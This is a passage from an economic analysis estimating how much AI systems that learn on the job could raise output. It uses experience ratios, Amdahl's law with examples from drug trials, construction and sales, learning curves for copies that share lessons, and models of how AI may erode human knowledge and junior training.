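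Patel's argument depends on the combined removal share of practice and coaching, which is the share of performance a worker would lose without either if she kept her schooling and could read the manual. The argument would be wrong if models that carried nothing over from one session to the next replaced most experienced staff in jobs that take people years to learn. A firm could test the predicted jump more directly by giving the same job to two copies of a model for six months and letting only one keep what it learned. If customers or managers could hardly tell the two apart at the end, learning on the job would be worth much less than Patel thinks, at least in that job.

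## Calculating how much faster learning would change economic output

Patel expected AI to jump in value once it learns on the job. We can estimate the likely size of that jump from how much better a system could get, how much sooner it would get there, and how much many copies would gain by sharing what they learn. The inputs here are illustrative unless attributed to a source or an earlier study, and readers with better figures for a particular job can use those instead.

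### How much better a system could get

Let R be an experienced worker's output divided by a new worker's. In the studies of measured output, R ranged from 1.07 for New York taxi drivers to 1.64 for call-centre agents. Suppose a firm's AI system answers chats as well as a new agent and never improves. An upgrade that let it instantly learn everything an experienced agent knows would raise its output by at most 64%. R includes gains from what agents learn from colleagues, so a system that learned only from its own attempts would probably gain less.

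Suppose systems like this produce 10% of a country's output. Multiplying their output by 1.64 would raise the total by 0.1 × 0.64, or 6.4%. This would be a one-time increase, not a higher growth rate, and it would require buyers for the extra output. Customers probably don't want 64% more support chats. If demand stayed the same, the firm could run 39% fewer copies (1 − 1/1.64), which would save little if the copies were already cheap.

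The gain is also much smaller for a system that already learns as fast as a person. Suppose an agent's output rises steadily from 100 to 164 over her first year and then stays there. Over five years she averages about 158, so learning instantly would add only 4%. The gain is larger where the work keeps changing. If the product changed so much every year that she had to start again, she would average 132, and learning instantly would add 24%.

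The gain from learning can exceed R in several situations. A system that starts at half a new agent's output would more than triple it by reaching the human plateau. A system might also pass that plateau if people stop improving because of their own limits rather than because there is nothing left to learn. For example, an agent forgets most of the faults she has seen, so a system that remembered them all might keep getting faster. The system could also change the job itself. If it noticed that hundreds of customers had the same problem and fixed the software, nobody would need to chat about that problem, and none of the gain would show up in a count of resolved chats.

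### How much sooner it would get there

A person's path to competence includes absorbing what others already know, practising with quick feedback, and waiting for slow outcomes. A machine may speed these up by very different amounts. Suppose the path takes a person five years, divided as follows:

| Part of the path | Share | Time for a person | Speed-up | Time for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
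| Absorbing what others know | 40% | 24 months | 1,000 | Less than a day |
| Practice with quick feedback | 40% | 24 months | 50 | About two weeks |
| Waiting for slow outcomes | 20% | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| Whole path | 100% | 60 months | 4.8 | 12.5 months |

A part that takes up a share p of the original time takes only p/s once it is s times as fast. Adding up the parts gives the new time as a fraction of the old, so

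overall speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Here the sum is 0.4/1,000 + 0.4/50 + 0.2/1 = 0.2084, and 1/0.2084 is about 4.8.

If slow outcomes take up only 2% of the path and the other parts 49% each, the sum falls to 0.0303, and the system learns about 33 times as fast as a person. The speedup is larger because the job involves less waiting, even though the machine is no better at reading or practising.

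If the waiting takes its usual time, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/p₃, which is 5 in the first case and 50 in the second. Making the system infinitely fast at reading and practising would raise the first figure only from 4.8 to 5. Halving the wait instead would raise it to 9.2. A forecaster with limited time should therefore find out how long a job's outcomes take to appear before estimating whether AI reads 1,000 or 10,000 times as fast as people do.

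The formula assumes that the parts follow one another and that a system waits as long as a person for each lesson, but neither has to be true. A thousand copies could each try a different sales pitch and compare the results after one sales cycle, while a single salesperson would need many cycles. A system could also avoid some of the waiting by studying old records, and could get through ten years of deals in an afternoon. But records show only what happened after the pitches that people made, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a job takes five rounds of trial and error and each round lasts a year, a million copies will still need five years.

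### How long slow outcomes take

Drug developers have some of the longest waits. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives about 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval for successful drugs in 2011–2020, made up of 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for regulatory review. If researchers first needed five years to find the drug, an AI that found it instantly would make the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast.

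These waits don't seem to be shrinking yet. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, reports that clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025. The time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months.

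Biology doesn't determine how long enrolment or the gaps between trials last, though, and AI might shorten both by finding suitable patients or preparing the next trial sooner. Development times already vary widely. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a median of 7.2 years for drugs against rare diseases, and one of them, adagrasib, took 2.9. A speed-up of 1 is therefore too low for the whole wait, but about right for the part in which patients take the drug and doctors monitor the effects.

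AI could also help by making drug programmes more likely to succeed, even if each trial took as long as before. The IQVIA Institute reports higher success rates among AI-driven programmes. If the chance of success rose from 10% to 20%, a company would need, on average, five programmes per approved drug instead of ten.

In construction, the wait depends on the size of the project. According to the Census Bureau, private American apartment projects completed in 2024–2025 took an average of 12.1 months from start to completion if they were worth less than $3 million, and 36.3 months if they were worth $100 million or more. A manager who handled the largest projects one at a time would finish about 15 in a 45-year career. NAHB's *Shorter Apartment Construction Time in 2025* (2026) reports an average of 18.9 months from permit to completion, compared with 12 months in 2013. The industry was short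 of skilled labour, and a system that learns quickly from documents wouldn't by itself fix that shortage.

Salespeople who sell to other businesses wait about a year to learn whether a pitch worked. B2B Marketing Directions (2025) reports that the average purchase in a survey by the software company 6sense took 10.1 months, down from 11.3 the year before. Gartner's *B2B Tech Buying Teams Are Struggling* gives more than 17 months for technology purchases. Both companies sell to firms that want faster sales, and their figures describe different kinds of purchases, so the range is more useful than either number. Sellers also get earlier hints, such as whether the customer answers their emails. A system could learn from those hints quickly, but it might learn to get replies instead of sales.

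The customer support agent is at the other end of the scale, because she usually finds out within 40 minutes whether she solved the problem. Waiting might take up 2% or less of the time she needs to become competent, so an AI system might reach the level of an experienced agent in days instead of a year. It might then have little left to gain, because the ceiling would still apply.

### How much copies would gain by sharing

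Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system handle the same number of cases each and follow Wright's 80% curve, where each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by a fifth. If they share everything they learn, each copy draws on 1,000 times as much experience as it would have alone. That is almost ten doublings, so unit cost falls to

0.8^(log₂ 1,000) = 0.8^9.97 = 0.11

or about 11% of what it would be if each copy learned only from its own cases. The result depends heavily on the curve:

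| Learning curve | Unit cost with 1,000 copies sharing | With a million copies sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (close to that of taxi drivers) | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% (close to Wright's airframes) | 11% | 1.2% |

The 11% also requires four assumptions, and relaxing any of them makes a large difference.

Lessons have to transfer from one copy's work to another's. If a copy learns only a tenth as much from another copy's case as from its own, each copy has the equivalent of about 101 times its own experience, and cost falls only to 23%. Such weak transfer would be likely if the copies worked for firms with different software and habits.

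Costs also have to keep falling. If 40% of the original cost is for things that experience can't reduce, such as electricity or materials, the total can't fall below 40% of the original, and it ends up at about 46%.

The cases have to be independent, too. If a faulty update breaks the payroll screen for everyone, 1,000 copies meet the same bug on the same morning and learn roughly what one copy would. Statisticians allow for this kind of overlap with the formula

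effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between cases. It comes from survey sampling, so it is only a rough guide to learning. With 1,000 cases and a correlation of just 0.05, the effective number is about 20, and it stays near 20 for a million cases. On an 80% curve, cost would then fall to 38% and adding more copies would hardly help.

Finally, customers have to let the AI company share lessons from their data. A support chat may contain salaries or bank details, and a law firm's files contain its clients' secrets. Firms may also refuse because they don't want competitors to learn their best agents' methods. If the 1,000 copies worked for 100 firms, and each firm allowed sharing only among its own ten copies, cost would fall to 48%.

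The 11% from the pooling calculation shouldn't be multiplied by the ceiling, because only the ceiling is based on the assumption that improvement plateaus. The ceiling is the safer guide for jobs where individual workers stop improving within a year. Pooling matters more where a whole industry has kept improving its process for decades, as aircraft makers have, or where problems are so rare that nobody encounters enough of them in one career.

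### What happens to human knowledge

People add to inherited knowledge when they practise and tell others what they found, and AI may change how much they practise and how much they share. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it treats inherited knowledge as a fixed stock that AI systems can draw on.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI advice affects people's incentive to learn. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor can't treat a patient well if she knows the symptoms but not how the disease works. People who work to learn about their own cases also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and explains the solution online. They get almost none of that wider benefit themselves, so they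 ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. AI advice about their own cases makes that effort less worthwhile.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X measures how precise it is, A is what people add in one period, and D is how much the world changes, then

next period's X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + A))

For example, suppose D is 0.1 and X is 4. People must add about 2.7 to keep X at 4. If they add only 2, X falls to 3.75. The smaller stock makes their effort less useful, so they add even less in the next period.

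Whether this decline ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort makes them cut their effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a positive level, though a lower one than without AI. If they cut it by more than 4%, general knowledge can shrink to nothing once it falls below a tipping point, and will do so from any starting level if AI advice is accurate enough.

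More accurate AI can therefore make people worse off in the long run, even though each person benefits from its advice. Under a further technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues find that long-run welfare peaks at some limited level of accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a policy that follows from the model, a temporary ban on such AI to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Improving how people pool knowledge, such as through public forums, always helps in the model and seems a much less costly policy to try first.

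The analysis is purely theoretical, so the thresholds aren't estimates for any real profession. There is some evidence for the mechanism in studies cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. These found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI, and that Wikipedia had a similar decline on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But the loss of knowledge may be smaller than the drop in posts, because many of the missing questions may have already been answered.

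The most doubtful assumption for a forecast about fast learners is that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues instead let AI produce a fixed amount, general knowledge no longer disappears, but more accurate AI advice still reduces it. A system that learned on the job and shared its lessons might add more as it improved. General knowledge might then not decline, at least in fields where the system could check its own discoveries.

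### Losing the tasks that people learn from

AI could also affect human knowledge through entry-level jobs. A junior lawyer reviews contracts both because the work needs to be done and because it teaches her to advise clients later.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, modelled an economy where each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. The best experts train several novices each, which spreads their methods. In the version of the model where experts can take on more than one project, output grows in each generation by a factor of

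ℓ^θ

where ℓ is the number of novices per expert and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. With θ at 0.5, output grows by 30% per generation if each expert trains 1.7 novices, but by 22% if automation cuts that to 1.5.

Output rises when firms first automate, because machines do the routine tasks better. Growth can slow later even if novices have as many jobs as before, since some of them now learn under less skilled experts. A novice might want to pay to work with the best expert, but she has no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't repossess what she learns. She can offer only her labour, which automation has made less valuable.

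Ide also describes the opposite effect. If automation saves experts enough supervision time, they can take on more projects and train more novices in total. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of places for novices better, because young workers have done worse than older ones in exposed occupations. But his model depends on who the remaining novices work for, which that evidence doesn't show.

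*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, examines when experts would still profit from training juniors. It compares the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio of the two is above e, or about 2.72, training remains at least as profitable as before. Below that, AI may cause the training to collapse. All of the measured values of R are below 2.72, but they come mostly from jobs that people learn within a year. The model concerns longer careers, such as law, where the ratio could be much higher.

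*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which workers learn at a rate proportional to the number of tasks left for people. If AI takes over four of an occupation's ten tasks, workers learn 40% more slowly. If managers also use AI to create two new tasks for people, workers learn only 20% more slowly, and with more than four new tasks they would learn faster than before.

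Which effect is larger depends partly on the price of AI. In slides from summer 2026, Afrouzi and colleagues find that falling AI prices increase human skill at first, because new tasks matter more, but that skill collapses once AI is very cheap. At that point, even a planner who accounted for learning would let machines do all the tasks. The collapse is efficient in this model because production no longer needs skilled people, but it is a disaster in the model of general knowledge because nothing can replace what people know. A forecaster has to decide which model better fits the field she studies.

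Experiments on whether AI users learn less are still small. Afrouzi and colleagues cite one by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly assigned workers to use AI and found that they gained less skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the number of participants as 64. During the outages at the support firm, however, agents who had followed the AI assistant's suggestions for three months worked faster even without it, which suggests that they had learned from it. AI could also give novices help that only a few used to get, such as examples from the best experts and answers to their questions at any hour. Whether they learn from it probably depends on whether they try the problem themselves before looking at the answer.

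These effects can be large and still take a long time to outweigh the immediate gain. Suppose AI raises output by 15% at once but cuts the yearly growth of know-how from 1.5% to 1.2%. Output would stay above its old path for about 47 years (ln(1.15) / (ln(1.015) − ln(1.012)) ≈ 47). If growth fell to 1% instead, output would stay above that path for about 28 years. The slower growth therefore matters little in a five-year forecast, though it becomes important in a forecast for 2070.

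### What to track

- R for AI systems, meaning how much better one performs after 1,000 cases at a firm than a copy that keeps nothing between sessions.
- R for people in jobs that take years to learn, measured in output instead of wages. A value of 5 in surgery or engineering would raise the ceiling there far above anything in the tenure studies.
- The time between a decision and its result, such as the length of drug trials, building projects and sales cycles. If these get much shorter, learning can speed up by more than the first time calculation allows.
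- The share of business customers who let an AI company train on their data, and whether systems improve faster as the number of copies grows.
- Which experts and firms junior workers go to, as Ide recommends, as well as how many of them find work.
- What people can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* warns that students' scores on assignments with AI and exams without it aren't directly comparable, because the two also differ in format, stakes and timing. Giving similar workers the same unaided test before and after a year with AI, alongside a group that didn't use it, would be more informative.
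- How many new problems people solve and explain in public, rather than the total number of posts. The number of visits to a forum could fall by half without much loss if the people who used to answer the hard questions were still there.
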